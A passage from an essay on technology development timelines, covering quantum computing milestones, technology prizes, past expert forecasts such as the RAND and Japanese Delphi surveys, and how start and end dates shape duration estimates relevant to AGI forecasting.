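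T gates also make decoding more urgent, because the machine may need a correction before it can carry out the next operation. In August, *Real-time decoder for a MegaQuOp quantum computer using a single CPU* (2026) stated that nobody had decoded errors in time throughout a universal computation at scale. On 2 December, Quantinuum (2026) announced what it believes is the first universal, error-corrected computation in which graphics processors (GPUs) decoded errors during the run. At seven points in the computation, the next step depended on the decoder.

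In a separate test, the same decoding system reduced the error rate per layer of operations from 10.79 percent to 0.719 percent. At the lower rate, about half of all runs would contain an error within 96 layers. The computation is a real step beyond storage, but it is very short compared with those that companies have promised their machines will run.

### The claim of quantum advantage

Some researchers have pursued an easier goal, which is to do a calculation, even a useless one, that no ordinary computer can match. In 2019 Google's 53-qubit chip took 200 seconds to produce samples that the company said would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. Within a few years, other researchers had cut the time on ordinary hardware to days, then hours, then minutes.

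On 30 July 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago made a stronger claim. UChicago News' *IBM, UChicago demonstrate ‘quantum advantage,’ outperforming traditional computers with a quantum computer* reported that their machine had run a circuit with 70 logical qubits and 468 T gates in about 15 minutes. The advance was a way to estimate the result's accuracy without simulating the circuit. IBM's research director said that the field was "firmly in the quantum advantage era".

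*Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the later 64-qubit version, in which the machine detected errors but did not correct them, so these logical qubits did less than the term suggests. The team discarded every run in which a check found a fault and kept about one in 2,600. It acknowledges that this cannot scale indefinitely, because larger circuits leave fewer clean runs.

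The claim to have beaten ordinary computers lasted a few months at most. Other researchers simulated the 70-qubit circuit with about 159 hours of GPU time, so the IBM team rearranged the qubits in a ring and published the 64-qubit version. In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues reproduced the 64-qubit version too (*Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, 2026). Eight GPUs took 864 seconds, compared with 870 for the quantum computer, and produced more accurate samples. Qiu and colleagues guaranteed an accuracy of at least 0.908, where 1 is perfect, and IBM's team guaranteed at least 0.349.

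The accuracy checks had made the circuit easier to simulate. The IBM team could put T gates only where they would not affect the checks, and in this circuit nearly all of those places came late. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of 73 layers, and late T gates make a circuit only slightly harder to simulate. A different design might avoid the problem, so this does not settle whether quantum advantage is possible. But forecasters should wait before concluding from such a claim that the goal has been reached.

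### The sceptics and the 2029 targets

The strongest sceptics argue that large quantum computers will never work. Gil Kalai, an Israeli mathematician, expects errors in different qubits to be linked in ways that defeat error correction. Mikhail Dyakonov, a physicist in Montpellier, argued in 2018 that nobody could control the enormous number of continuous quantities that describe a large quantum machine.

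Results from 2024 to 2026 count against both objections. Measuring the checks turns a small drift into either no error or a definite error that the decoder can fix, so error correction does not require control of each quantity. Lavasani and colleagues looked for links between errors at different times and found significant ones only between neighbouring rounds. Kalai could still be right about machines with thousands of qubits, which nobody has tested in this way, but logical errors have so far fallen as the theory predicts.

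Other doubts are about how much work remains. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech told *New Scientist* that the October result was impressive, but it remains to be seen whether error rates stay as low in more complex operations. Thomas Wong of Creighton University said that known useful applications need around 100 logical qubits, while Helios has 98 physical ones. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories was more positive, saying in Quantinuum's October press release that a scaled-up version could be reliable enough for useful work with fewer than a million physical qubits. That limit is much higher than the company's 30,000.

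The estimated number of qubits needed has also fallen. In 2021 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common form of encryption would take 20 million physical qubits. *Early Fault-Tolerant Magic State Synthesis and Spacetime Efficient Analog Rotations* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Gidney of less than a million, and a 2026 paper arguing that as few as 10,000 qubits made from atoms could run Shor's algorithm. Nobody has built these machines, but better algorithms and error-correcting codes have removed much of the work engineers expected.

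Several organisations have set dates:

- Quantinuum plans to have Apollo, a universal error-corrected computer, available by 2029.
- IBM plans to deliver Starling in 2029, with about 200 logical qubits and the ability to run 100 million operations, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits* (2026). IBM (2026) says that it will invest more than $10 billion in quantum computing over five years.
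- Amazon's cloud business and the company QuEra published a plan in June 2026 to reach error-corrected computing within two years, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing*.
- The US Department of Energy is offering up to $215 million in a contest to reach 100 logical qubits and 100,000 hard operations by the end of 2028. This is about 230 times as many hard operations as IBM has demonstrated, according to OKdiario's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits*.

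The dates are inside-view forecasts by companies that benefit from optimism, and similar dates for fusion machines have already slipped. OKdiario reports that the Japanese company NEC, which made the first superconducting qubit in 1999, recently abandoned its eight-qubit machine.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, is running a more independent test of whether anyone can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose results are worth more than the machine costs. Six companies have reached the stage in which government experts test their hardware. The programme's director said in October that "we increasingly expect" someone to succeed by then, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*.

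### What physicists have and have not reached

Feynman's 1982 paper is a reasonable date for the posing of the goal, though it described a simulator rather than a fully universal machine. Counting from then gives these times up to December 2026:

| Finish line | Reached? | Years from 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Run a quantum algorithm on two qubits | 1998 | 16 |
| Store a logical qubit with fewer errors as the code grows | 2024 | 42 |
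| Do the same for operations between logical qubits | By 2026, for Clifford gates | 44 |
| Run a universal computation with errors decoded as it runs | 2026, on a small scale, according to Quantinuum | 44 |
| Beat every ordinary computer at a checkable task | Claimed in 2026, then matched | Disputed |
| Run about 100 reliable logical qubits | No | More than 44 |
| Factor a number used in encryption | No | More than 44 |
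| Do work worth more than the machine costs | No | More than 44 |

The goal of building a useful quantum computer is therefore still unmet after 44 years, or 41 counting from Deutsch's universal machine. Factoring has been an explicit goal for only 32 years, since Shor's algorithm.

Far more work has been done in the 44 years of quantum computing than in the 108 years between Babbage's manuscript and ENIAC, so the 44 years are better evidence of how hard the task is. Few people worked on quantum computers before 1994, but laboratories have done so continuously since, and governments and companies now spend billions of dollars on them. If IBM or Quantinuum delivers a useful machine in 2029, it will have taken 47 years, including perhaps a dozen in which little work was done.

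## Prizes and lists of goals written in advance

People chose the earlier cases, from flight to the quantum computer, after most of the outcomes were known. A prize sponsor writes down the goal before anyone knows whether it is achievable, so the failures stay on record. The rules also set a start date and, if the sponsor drafts them well, define what counts as success. Old lists of predictions also include the failures, but most define success less clearly.

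### Did Harrison win the longitude reward?

In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a method of finding longitude at sea that was accurate to half a degree after a voyage to the West Indies. Astronomers had known since the sixteenth century that a navigator could find longitude by comparing local time, worked out from the sun, with the time at home, but no clock kept good enough time on a rolling ship. The earth turns half a degree in two minutes, so on a six-week voyage a clock could drift by only about three seconds a day.

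John Harrison, a carpenter who taught himself clockmaking, spent about thirty years building sea clocks. His son William took the fourth, a large watch known as H4, to Jamaica, arriving in January 1762. The watch was five seconds off, after allowing for the rate at which Harrison had said it would gain or lose. That error equals 1¼ minutes of longitude, and the Longitude Act allowed 30. The Naval Historical Society of Australia argues that he thoroughly deserved the £20,000 prize, but the Act also required a "generally practicable and useful" method.

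The Board of Longitude, which judged the claims, wanted another trial because nobody knew Jamaica's longitude very precisely and one good voyage might have been luck. On a voyage to Barbados in 1764, H4 was out by 39.2 seconds, about a third of the permitted error.

By then the Board was worried about whether other makers could copy H4, which had taken years to build, because one watch could not guide a whole navy. A new Act in 1765 promised Harrison half the reward for explaining how H4 worked and the rest once others had made similar watches. The Harrisons thought they had already won and that the Board had unfairly changed the rules, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* The Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, then tested H4 at Greenwich for ten months, and it performed badly. Harrison challenged the results, and he had some reason to be suspicious, since Maskelyne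 favoured a rival method based on the moon's position. But it was fair of the Board to ask whether H4 could be copied, and the watchmaker Larcum Kendall showed in 1769 that it could, with a copy that James Cook later took to the Pacific.

Harrison appealed to King George III, who tested a fifth timekeeper himself, and in 1773 Parliament granted Harrison £8,750. XNATMAP's *The Longitude Reward* points out that this money came through a supply Act, outside the longitude legislation. The Captain Cook Society's *Solving the problem of longitude* tells the popular version, in which Harrison finally received his reward with this grant. According to the encyclopedia entry *Longitude prize*, he received a total of £23,065 over 36 years. That was more than the advertised sum, but the Board never paid him the second half of the reward.

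The goal therefore took 48 years measured to the Jamaica voyage, 50 to the Barbados voyage, 55 to Kendall's copy and 59 to Parliament's payment. The Barbados voyage is probably the fairest endpoint, because by then H4 had passed the accuracy test twice. Spain had offered a reward before Parliament did, and its 1598 offer came 166 years before the Barbados voyage.

### Nineteen prizes

No complete list of technology prizes exists, so the table combines the ones people cite most often with seven others that had fairly clear terms, including two for AI. A plus sign means that nobody has won the prize, so the goal takes longer than the figure given.

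| Prize | Task | Offered | Won or ended | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude | Find longitude at sea to half a degree | 1714 | 1764 | 50 |
| French food preservation | Keep food from spoiling | 1795 | 1810 | 15 |
| *Daily Mail* | Fly the Atlantic within 72 hours | 1913 | 1919 | 6 |
| Orteig | Fly non-stop between New York and Paris | 1919 | 1927 | 8 |
| Kremer | Fly a figure of eight by muscle power | 1959 | 1977 | 18 |
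| Feynman, motor | Build a motor 1/64 inch across | 1959 | 1960 | 1 |
| Feynman, page | Shrink a page of text 25,000 times | 1959 | 1985 | 26 |
| Fredkin | Beat the world chess champion by computer | 1980 | 1997 | 17 |
| Sikorsky | Hover for a minute by muscle power | 1980 | 2013 | 33 |
| Loebner | Pass for human in conversation | 1990 | Last held 2019 | 29+ |
| Ansari X Prize | Reach space twice in two weeks with private money | 1996 | 2004 | 8 |
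| America's Space Prize | Carry five people to orbit twice | 2004 | Lapsed 2010 | 5+ |
| Netflix | Improve film recommendations by 10 percent | 2006 | 2009 | 3 |
| Archon Genomics | Read 100 human genomes quickly and cheaply | 2006 | Cancelled 2013 | 7+ |
| Google Lunar X Prize | Land a private robot on the moon and drive it 500 metres | 2007 | Lapsed 2018 | 10+ |
| Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance | Show quickly whether an infection needs antibiotics, and which | 2014 | 2024 | 10 |
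| XPRIZE Carbon Removal | Remove 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year | 2021 | 2025 | 4 |
| Vesuvius Challenge | Read passages from a burnt Roman scroll without opening it | 2023 | 2024 | 1 |
| XPRIZE Healthspan | Reverse at least ten years of age-related decline | 2023 | Open | 3+ |

The 14 prizes that were won took a median of about 9 years. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard way to handle unfinished cases, raises the median to 15 years by counting the five unwon prizes as still open. That higher figure comes from a single entry, the French prize for preserving food, whose start date is doubtful. Without it, the median falls to 10 years. In the usual account, the government offered 12,000 francs in 1795 and paid Nicolas Appert, a confectioner, for sealing food in glass jars and boiling them. Some historians doubt that there was a competition and think the ministry simply paid him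 to publish his method.

Some prizes went unwon for reasons other than the difficulty of the task. The organisers of the Archon prize cancelled it because they saw no need for an incentive when companies were already cutting the cost of sequencing so fast. The Google prize expired before anyone won it, and one finalist, the Israeli group SpaceIL, reached the moon a year after the deadline but crashed. Among the prizes that were won, the carbon removal prize had a fixed closing date, so its four years partly reflect the organisers' schedule.

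A prize can also run for years before a serious competitor appears. Henry Kremer, a British industrialist, first offered £5,000 for muscle-powered flight and accepted only British entrants. He later raised the prize to £50,000 and opened it to everyone. The American engineer Paul MacCready started work in 1976 and won about a year later. Like the Wrights, he worked on the problem for only a small part of the total wait.

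### Why prize durations run short

Sponsors usually want someone to win, so they choose goals that look within reach, more like Kennedy's moon landing than Cayley's aeroplane. In May 1919 Raymond Orteig, a New York hotelier, offered a prize for a nonstop flight between New York and Paris. Three weeks later John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland, a little over half that distance. To win the Ansari X Prize, a private team had to do roughly what an American government rocket plane had done in 1963.

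Deadlines further bias the record toward short times, because a sponsor who closes a contest after ten years will never record a success that took thirty. Few private sponsors could run a prize for a fusion power plant, because competitors would have to spend billions of dollars before knowing whether they had won.

Even so, sponsors often misjudge what is achievable. In a lecture in December 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman offered two prizes of $1,000, one for building a tiny motor and one for shrinking a page of text. He hoped the motor would require a new way of making things, and was disappointed when William McLellan, an engineer, built one within a year using tweezers and a microscope. Shrinking the page took about 28 times as long, until 1985, when Tom Newman, a graduate student at Stanford, did it with a beam of electrons.

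The prize median of 10 to 15 years is best treated as a low estimate of how long ambitious goals take, because sponsors chose goals they thought one team could reach at a cost that a prize might justify. The spread may be more useful than the median, since even among these goals, three of the 14 winners took more than 25 years.

### Robert Boyle's wish list

In the 1660s the chemist Robert Boyle wrote down 24 things he hoped science would achieve. He had no money at stake, so he didn't have to be as cautious as a prize sponsor. His list included the art of flying, a reliable way to find longitude, light and very hard armour, drugs to relieve pain and improve memory, the transmutation of metals, and the prolongation of life. He also wanted people to grow to gigantic size and to learn, by training alone, to swim like fish.

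A strict reader might credit Boyle with about half the items on his list, though people often cite it as a set of prophecies that nearly all came true. The higher count depends on generous scoring. Modern readers tend to take his hope of curing diseases "by Transplantation" as a forecast of organ transplants, but in his day the word could mean drawing a disease out of a patient and into an animal or plant. He also asked for a ship that could sail with all winds and a ship that could not sink, and engineers have built only the first.

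Among the items on Boyle's list with clear finish lines, longitude took about a century and powered flight about 240 years. Both figures are much longer than those for the corresponding prize or programme, because Boyle was listing wishes and had no design for either. He also gave no dates, so the list can show how many of his wishes came true but not whether he was too optimistic.

### The RAND panels of 1964

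Modern lists usually give dates. Gordon and Helmer (1964) described one exercise, run at the RAND Corporation, in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. RAND was a think tank that did much of its work for the US Air Force. They approached about 150 experts, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Half of those 82 worked at RAND or advised it. The experts worked in six panels on subjects such as scientific breakthroughs, automation and space.

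Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, which keeps experts apart so that the most persuasive speaker cannot dominate. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. Members gave the probability that each proposed breakthrough would happen in each of several periods, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each member thought it had an even chance. They then showed the panel the spread of answers, asked members with unusual views for their reasons, and repeated the questions.

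The panels' answers moved closer together, but some also moved a long way. The median date for wide use of drugs that alter personality was 2050 in the first round, 2000 in the second and 1983 in the third. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question between rounds and some panel members had been replaced, so they could not say how much of the shift came from experts changing their minds.

The automation list included something close to AGI, a machine that could understand a standard IQ test printed in English and score above 150. The panel expected it sooner than newspapers printed in the home. No machine came near such a score in the twentieth century.

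Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 61 of the RAND forecasts. She counted a forecast as right if the actual wait was within 30 percent of the predicted wait. For example, a forecast made in 1964 for 1984 was right if the event happened between 1978 and 1990. By this test, 11 of the 61 (18 percent) were right.

In Mullins's study, forecasts from expert opinion, nearly all of them RAND's, succeeded 17 percent of the time, below the 21 percent she estimated for random guesses. She nevertheless concludes that every forecasting method she studied beat uninformed guessing. She tested whether the experts were clearly worse than guessing and found that they were not, but this does not show that they were better.

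Of the 58 expert forecasts in her main analysis, 19 had come true, on average about six years earlier than predicted. That average leaves out the 39 that had not come true, and any of those that eventually do will mostly be late, so it doesn't show that the experts were too pessimistic overall. Mullins's broader finding that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late has the same survivorship bias.

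The count also depends on how strictly the scorer reads each item. Mullins noticed that some RAND forecasts described things that already existed, such as a light rocket weapon for soldiers, who had used the bazooka since 1942. In a short RAND article, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) says that "many predictions came true" and names artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation. Oral contraceptives had already been on sale in the United States for four years when Gordon and Helmer published. Bauman also lists some misses, including control of gravity and ageing.

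### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, another American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they called "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale. The top two grades meant the innovation had arrived, and he counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was in that range.

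*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) found that about 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business, and television broadcast directly from satellites to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The raters disagreed most about vague items, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

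Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that a responsible expert could argue that each innovation was very likely to arrive by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. This could mean that they expected more than 90 items to come true, or only that they thought most were likely. Muehlhauser doubts the weaker reading, because they followed the hundred with 25 "less likely" items and described those as even bets, give or take a factor of five. That covers probabilities from about 17 to 83 percent, so each of the main hundred should have been above 83 percent. If so, they expected about twice as many successes as they got.

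Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communications were correct, far more than in any other field. Kay (1998) had similarly argued in *The future is not what it used to be* that a forecaster in 1966 who projected recent progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. Kay added that some items failed for lack of demand. Automated grocery stores were technically feasible, but he thought people did not want them. Goals that nobody seriously pursued therefore lower a list's success rate, as do goals that engineers could not reach.

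Computing may have made the whole list look better than forecasts usually do. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the American predictions he studied had come true or were in progress. Specialists did no better in their own fields than non-specialists did.

### Japan's surveys since 1971

Japan has the largest record. Its government has surveyed experts about every five years since 1971, using two rounds of Delphi questionnaires that look thirty years ahead. The first survey covered 644 topics and the fifth, published in 1992, covered 1,149. Panels of experts later judged whether each topic had come about.

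Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70 percent of the topics in the first five surveys had been realised. This sounds much better than the American lists, but it includes partial successes, and some topics had been given almost forty years. The Institute for Future Engineering (2011), in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, gives the results about twenty years after each survey:

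| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Even the 64 percent in the first row is probably too high. *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, from NISTEP, the institute that runs the surveys, reports that assessors checked only 530 of the 644 topics. They seem to have left out topics with later predicted dates, except those that had already come true. If none of the 114 missing topics had been even partly realised after twenty years, the share at least partly realised was 53 percent.

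The later surveys had harder questions, so the fall from 28 to 10 percent does not show that Japanese experts got worse at forecasting. Experts expected about 24 percent of the topics in the first survey to be realised soon, compared with under 2 percent in the fifth. Topics in the later surveys were also more often about a technology's spread through society, and assessors tended to mark these as partly realised.

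Yokoo found that information and communications had a high share of full successes, which fits Albright's result, while transport and energy did badly. Health and the environment scored well only when partial successes counted. Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure overall and accounted for more than three-quarters of the failures in medicine. In energy, transport and space, cost was often as important as technical difficulty. In communications, topics often failed because a different technology had met the same need, much as lenacapavir has met some of the need for an HIV vaccine.

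The assessors did not compare predicted and actual dates, so the surveys give no average delay. Some individual forecasts were too early and others too late. Experts in the fifth survey expected an HIV vaccine by 2003 and a permanently staffed moon base by 2015. They also expected scientists to finish reading the human genome in 2010, about seven years after the main project declared it complete, and a treatment for AIDS in 2006, a decade after effective drug combinations arrived. Just before scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, experts in the sixth survey predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would take until 2015.

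Yokoo attributes the error about cloning to the Delphi method, because a median hides the views of the few experts who foresee a breakthrough. The experts made the opposite mistake about drugs to stop cancer from spreading. In every survey that included the topic, they predicted success in fifteen to twenty years, and the predicted date moved later each time. In the fifth survey, they expected treatments to be in practical use by 2007. In the ninth, held in 2009, they expected the drug to exist by 2023 and to be widely used in clinics by 2032.

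## When the clock starts and what stops it

A prize or a survey has a start date, but for most other goals someone has to choose one afterwards. It can be when people first wanted the technology, when a technical route to it opened, or when a serious programme began.

### Three places to start

Counting from the first wish for a technology measures how long people have wanted it, which for most things worth inventing is a very long time. The Greeks told the story of Icarus more than two thousand years before the Wrights flew. Lucian of Samosata sent his characters to the moon in the second century, and Jules Verne did the same in 1865, 104 years before Apollo 11. Verne included far more engineering, but his giant cannon would have killed the travellers. In 1935 the American sociologist Colum Gilfillan estimated that inventions took an average of 176 years to get from the first idea to the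 first working machine or patent, but only about 50 from the first serious work to important use. A sceptic can use old wishes to make any technology look centuries away, and an enthusiast can use them to argue that modern engineers quickly manage what defeated everyone before.

Counting from the technical opening measures how long people take to turn a known route into a working device, including any years when nobody tries. Crawford (2019), a writer on the history of industry, points out that people often dropped an early discovery and picked it up again much later. The ancient Greeks knew that amber could collect static electricity, but some two thousand years passed before William Gilbert showed that other materials do the same.

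Hindsight can also influence the choice of start date. A table in *How Is Science Done?* gives 26 years for nuclear energy, from 1919 to 1945. Counting from the discovery of fission, the bomb took about 7 years. The 1919 date presumably marks Rutherford's first deliberate change of one element into another, which did not provide a way to release energy on a useful scale. In the same table, medical X-rays took about a month, because doctors could use the discovery almost unchanged.

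Counting from the start of a programme measures how long a funded effort takes, which is often what a government or company wants to know. But funders tend to wait until success looks likely, as Kennedy and the US Army both did, so this count leaves out the years when nobody knew whether the goal was achievable. A forecaster may be judging a technology that is still at that stage.

### Ten cases

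The table gives both counts for ten cases. A plus sign marks an open goal, with the time elapsed up to December 2026.

| Goal | Technical opening | Programme start | Finish line | Years from opening | Years from programme start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1938: fission found | 1942: Manhattan Project | 1945: Trinity | 7 | 3 |
| Polio vaccine | 1908: virus identified | 1938: US polio charity founded | 1955: vaccine licensed | 47 | 17 |
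| Moon landing | 1903: rocket equation | 1961: Kennedy's speech | 1969: Apollo 11 | 66 | 8 |
| Flight | 1809: Cayley's paper | 1899: Wrights begin | 1903: first powered flights | 94 | 4 |
| Computer | 1837: Babbage's manuscript | 1943: US Army funds ENIAC | 1945: ENIAC runs | 108 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccine | 1880: parasite seen | 1966: US aid agency funds research | 2021: WHO recommends RTS,S | 141 | 55 |
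| HIV vaccine | 1983: virus identified | 1984: US government announces its hopes for a vaccine | None yet | 43+ | 42+ |
| Useful quantum computer | 1982: Feynman's paper | 1995: sustained laboratory work | None yet | 44+ | 31+ |
| Cure for cancer | 1971 (see below) | 1971: National Cancer Act | None yet | 55+ | 55+ |
| Fusion power plant | 1946: Thomson and Blackman's patent | 1951: national programmes | None yet | 80+ | 75+ |

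The cases rank very differently when timed from the technical opening than when timed from the programme start. The computer took longer from its technical opening than any other finished goal except the malaria vaccine, but it took the least time of all from its programme start.

Counting from the programme start cuts the time by more than half for all six goals that have been reached, but by less than a third for the four still open. Some of this difference is real, because there were long periods when hardly anyone worked on flight or the computer. But some of it comes from hindsight, because once a team has succeeded, people tend to start the clock with that team. Nobody knows who will build the first fusion power plant, so its clock starts with the first national programmes. If Commonwealth Fusion Systems builds one in the early 2030s, someone could count from the company's founding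 in 2018 and conclude that fusion took about fifteen years.

Dating every programme from the first sustained effort by anyone would be fairer, though people will disagree about what counts as sustained. Forecasters should date AGI by the same rule they choose for the other programmes.

Several entries in the table are doubtful. Cancer, for example, has no clear technical opening. The best candidate is Bishop and Varmus's 1976 discovery about cancer genes, but that came five years after the National Cancer Act. The table uses the Act's date, 1971, for both columns because a programme can hardly be older than its goal. The campaigners posed their goal in 1969, so it has been open for 57 years.

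A technical opening should also be published, and two of these were not. Babbage described his engine in a private manuscript, and the British government kept the fusion patent secret. Counting from published work would make the wait 103 years for the computer and at least 92 for fusion, although the 1934 fusion paper described a reaction, not a way to build a reactor.

The programme dates are even more open to argument:

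- The polio entry starts with the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin Roosevelt founded and which later paid for Salk's work. Flexner's institute was already studying polio by 1911, so 44 years would also be defensible.
- Counting from Zuse's first work in 1935 would give the computer 10 years instead of 2.
- Work on RTS,S itself began in the 1980s, which would cut the malaria figure from 55 years to between 32 and 41.
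- The quantum entry starts in the year experimenters built the first quantum logic gate. Starting with Shor's algorithm would add only a year.

### Three places to stop

The clock can stop at the first demonstration, at the first useful device, or when the technology is in wide use. Flight was first demonstrated in 1903, and the first useful airplane followed in 1905. Passenger aviation came into wide use in about 1931, on average, in the countries that Fink and colleagues studied.

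The first demonstration of an invention is the easiest milestone to date, but the invention may not be very useful at that point. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* argues that an invention has to be powerful, efficient and reliable enough for practical use. Early light bulbs, for example, burned out too quickly, and early computing machines were too slow.

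The kind of finish line varies across the ten cases. Flight counts as finished after a few short hops that were useless for transport, while fusion has to run a power plant and a quantum computer has to do useful work. If a first demonstration were enough, half of the open goals would count as finished. Fusion would have finished in December 2022, after 76 years, and quantum computing in 1998, after 16, when physicists ran an algorithm on two qubits.

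The stricter standard suits fusion and quantum computing, because most funders are paying for a power plant or a useful computer. But Cayley wanted air travel, not just a short hop, so the same standard suits flight too. The first scheduled passenger service by aeroplane began in 1914, 105 years after his paper.

Similar published figures can measure time to different endpoints. In 1933 Gilfillan and his colleague William Ogburn estimated a median of 33 years from the origin of an invention to the point where it was ready for sale, according to *Innovation Without the Word* (2013). The energy study by Gross and colleagues found a median of 32 years, but they counted until the product was in wide use. They also found a median of 18 years from invention to market and another 18 from market to wide use, so by their measure an invention that has just gone on sale is only about halfway to wide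 use.

Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, tested how much the choice of dates matters. They timed the formative phase, the early period before a product is established in the market, for 16 technologies. Their preferred measure runs from the first continuous commercial production to adoption by 2.5 percent of potential users, and it gave an average of 22 years. When they used the earliest start and the latest end that any of their markers allowed, the average for the same technologies was 75 years.

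Wind power took either 15 or 115 years, depending on the dates chosen. People first generated electricity from wind in the 1890s, but continuous production in Denmark began almost a century later. Fluid catalytic cracking, a method of refining oil, took either 4 or 5 years, so the choice of dates hardly mattered. Even the longest figures are not a base rate for reaching a new goal, because they exclude any time before the first significant prototype.

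### Brooks's four time scales

The roboticist Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, blames many bad predictions on people who jump between different stages of a technology's development:

| Stage | How long it takes | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| From a research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, "sixty years" |
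| Hype | No figure given | AI agents, which went from no bus advertisements in San Francisco to a great many in about a year |
| From a solid product to mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, begun in 1991 and adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use | Shipping containers |

Hype can overlap with the other stages. If the others happen one after another, a technology takes at least 80 years to go from a research idea to a changed economy.

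Driverless cars are his best example of how far apart the finish lines can be. In 1987 Brooks heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. He rode in a Google prototype in 2012. By the summer of 2026 its successor, Waymo, had a licence to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. So driverless cars passed the first demonstration at least 39 years ago and are now useful to some people, but they are still not in wide use. (On the ride he describes, the car dropped him off in the wrong place.)

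His account of neural networks also shows how easily the start date can change depending on which event you choose. He begins with a 1943 model of the neuron, 69 years before the breakthrough in image recognition he describes in 2012. Today's language models came about a decade later. His figure of sixty years fits best if the clock starts in 1960, when researchers settled on the kind of artificial neuron they still use.

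These rules of thumb come from one expert, Brooks, who chose the examples himself. One example, which he recalls in *Deployment at scale takes decades*, is a contribution from his own research that took thirty years to start becoming practical. When a reader suggested that the stages are getting shorter, Brooks dismissed this as the usual mistake of thinking that this time is different.

The evidence is less clear than his reply implies. Bento and Wilson found no clear trend towards shorter formative phases. Newer products did seem to develop and spread faster in Gross and colleagues' sample, but it was small. Their method can also make recent products look quick. If a product's market is still growing, its peak to date is lower than its final peak will be, so it reaches a fifth of that peak sooner.

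### Goals with no day of success

The moon landing was a binary milestone, because the astronauts either landed and returned or did not. No single event marks success for an incremental goal, so reasonable people can date that success decades apart.

Weather forecasting is a good example. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier showed that forecasters with a telegraph could have predicted a storm that struck the Black Sea in 1854. *The Times* began printing daily forecasts in 1861, and by the next spring newspapers were mocking them. In 1922 Lewis Fry Richardson published a way to calculate the weather from physics, but he imagined thousands of people doing the arithmetic. The first computer forecast, made on ENIAC in 1950, took about 24 hours to produce and covered a 24-hour period. Forecasters began using computers routinely in 1955, and satellites and faster machines have since improved the forecasts.

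Weather forecasting took 7 years to get from the storm of 1854 to the first daily forecasts, 96 to the first computer forecast, and 101 to routine use of computers. It took longer still to produce forecasts that most people trust, and nobody can say which year that happened.

Machine translation has several dates that could count as success, though a literary translator might reject them all. In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating a few dozen carefully chosen Russian sentences, using a vocabulary of 250 words. They expected to solve the whole problem within three to five years. From 1977, a Canadian system translated weather forecasts from English into French, which was useful but very narrow. Free translation reached the web in 1997, and Google's switch to neural networks in 2016 made its translations much better.

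Steady progress in machine translation can also feel sudden to its users. A system that gets 75 percent of sentences right may be little more useful than one that gets 50 percent right, because readers cannot tell which sentences to trust. At 95 percent, the same readers may use it every day. People who need greater accuracy will say that success came later, or that it has not come yet.

Ogburn and Gilfillan thought most inventions grow through many small improvements, as *Innovation Without the Word* recounts. This is partly true even of flight. The Wrights relied on a century of work on wings and engines, and we can date flight to a single day mainly because people agree that their step was decisive.

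Anyone collecting durations needs a date for each case, so binary goals are much more likely to get into the sample. Of the ten goals in the table, only cancer is plainly incremental, although malaria vaccines also give partial protection. By contrast, in four of Japan's first five surveys, which listed topics in advance, assessors marked more than half of the topics as partly realised. Leaving such goals out makes durations look more exact than they are. It probably also makes them look shorter, because a single demonstration can stop the clock on a binary goal.

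A sponsor can turn an incremental goal into a binary one by fixing a number in advance, as the National Cancer Institute did with its target for 2000 and the WHO and its partners did with their malaria target for 2025. Because both targets were clear, everyone could see that researchers had missed them.

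## The distribution of durations when failures and open goals are counted

Once a set of goals has start and finish dates, a forecaster can ask how long a typical one took. Davidson took a median of 75 years from his 11 successes, and his supplement on them, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, gives a mean of 78. The supplement lists ten achievements "without any pretence at completeness". Its entry on DNA has two end dates, and counting that entry twice gives 11 spans with the same median and mean:

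| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
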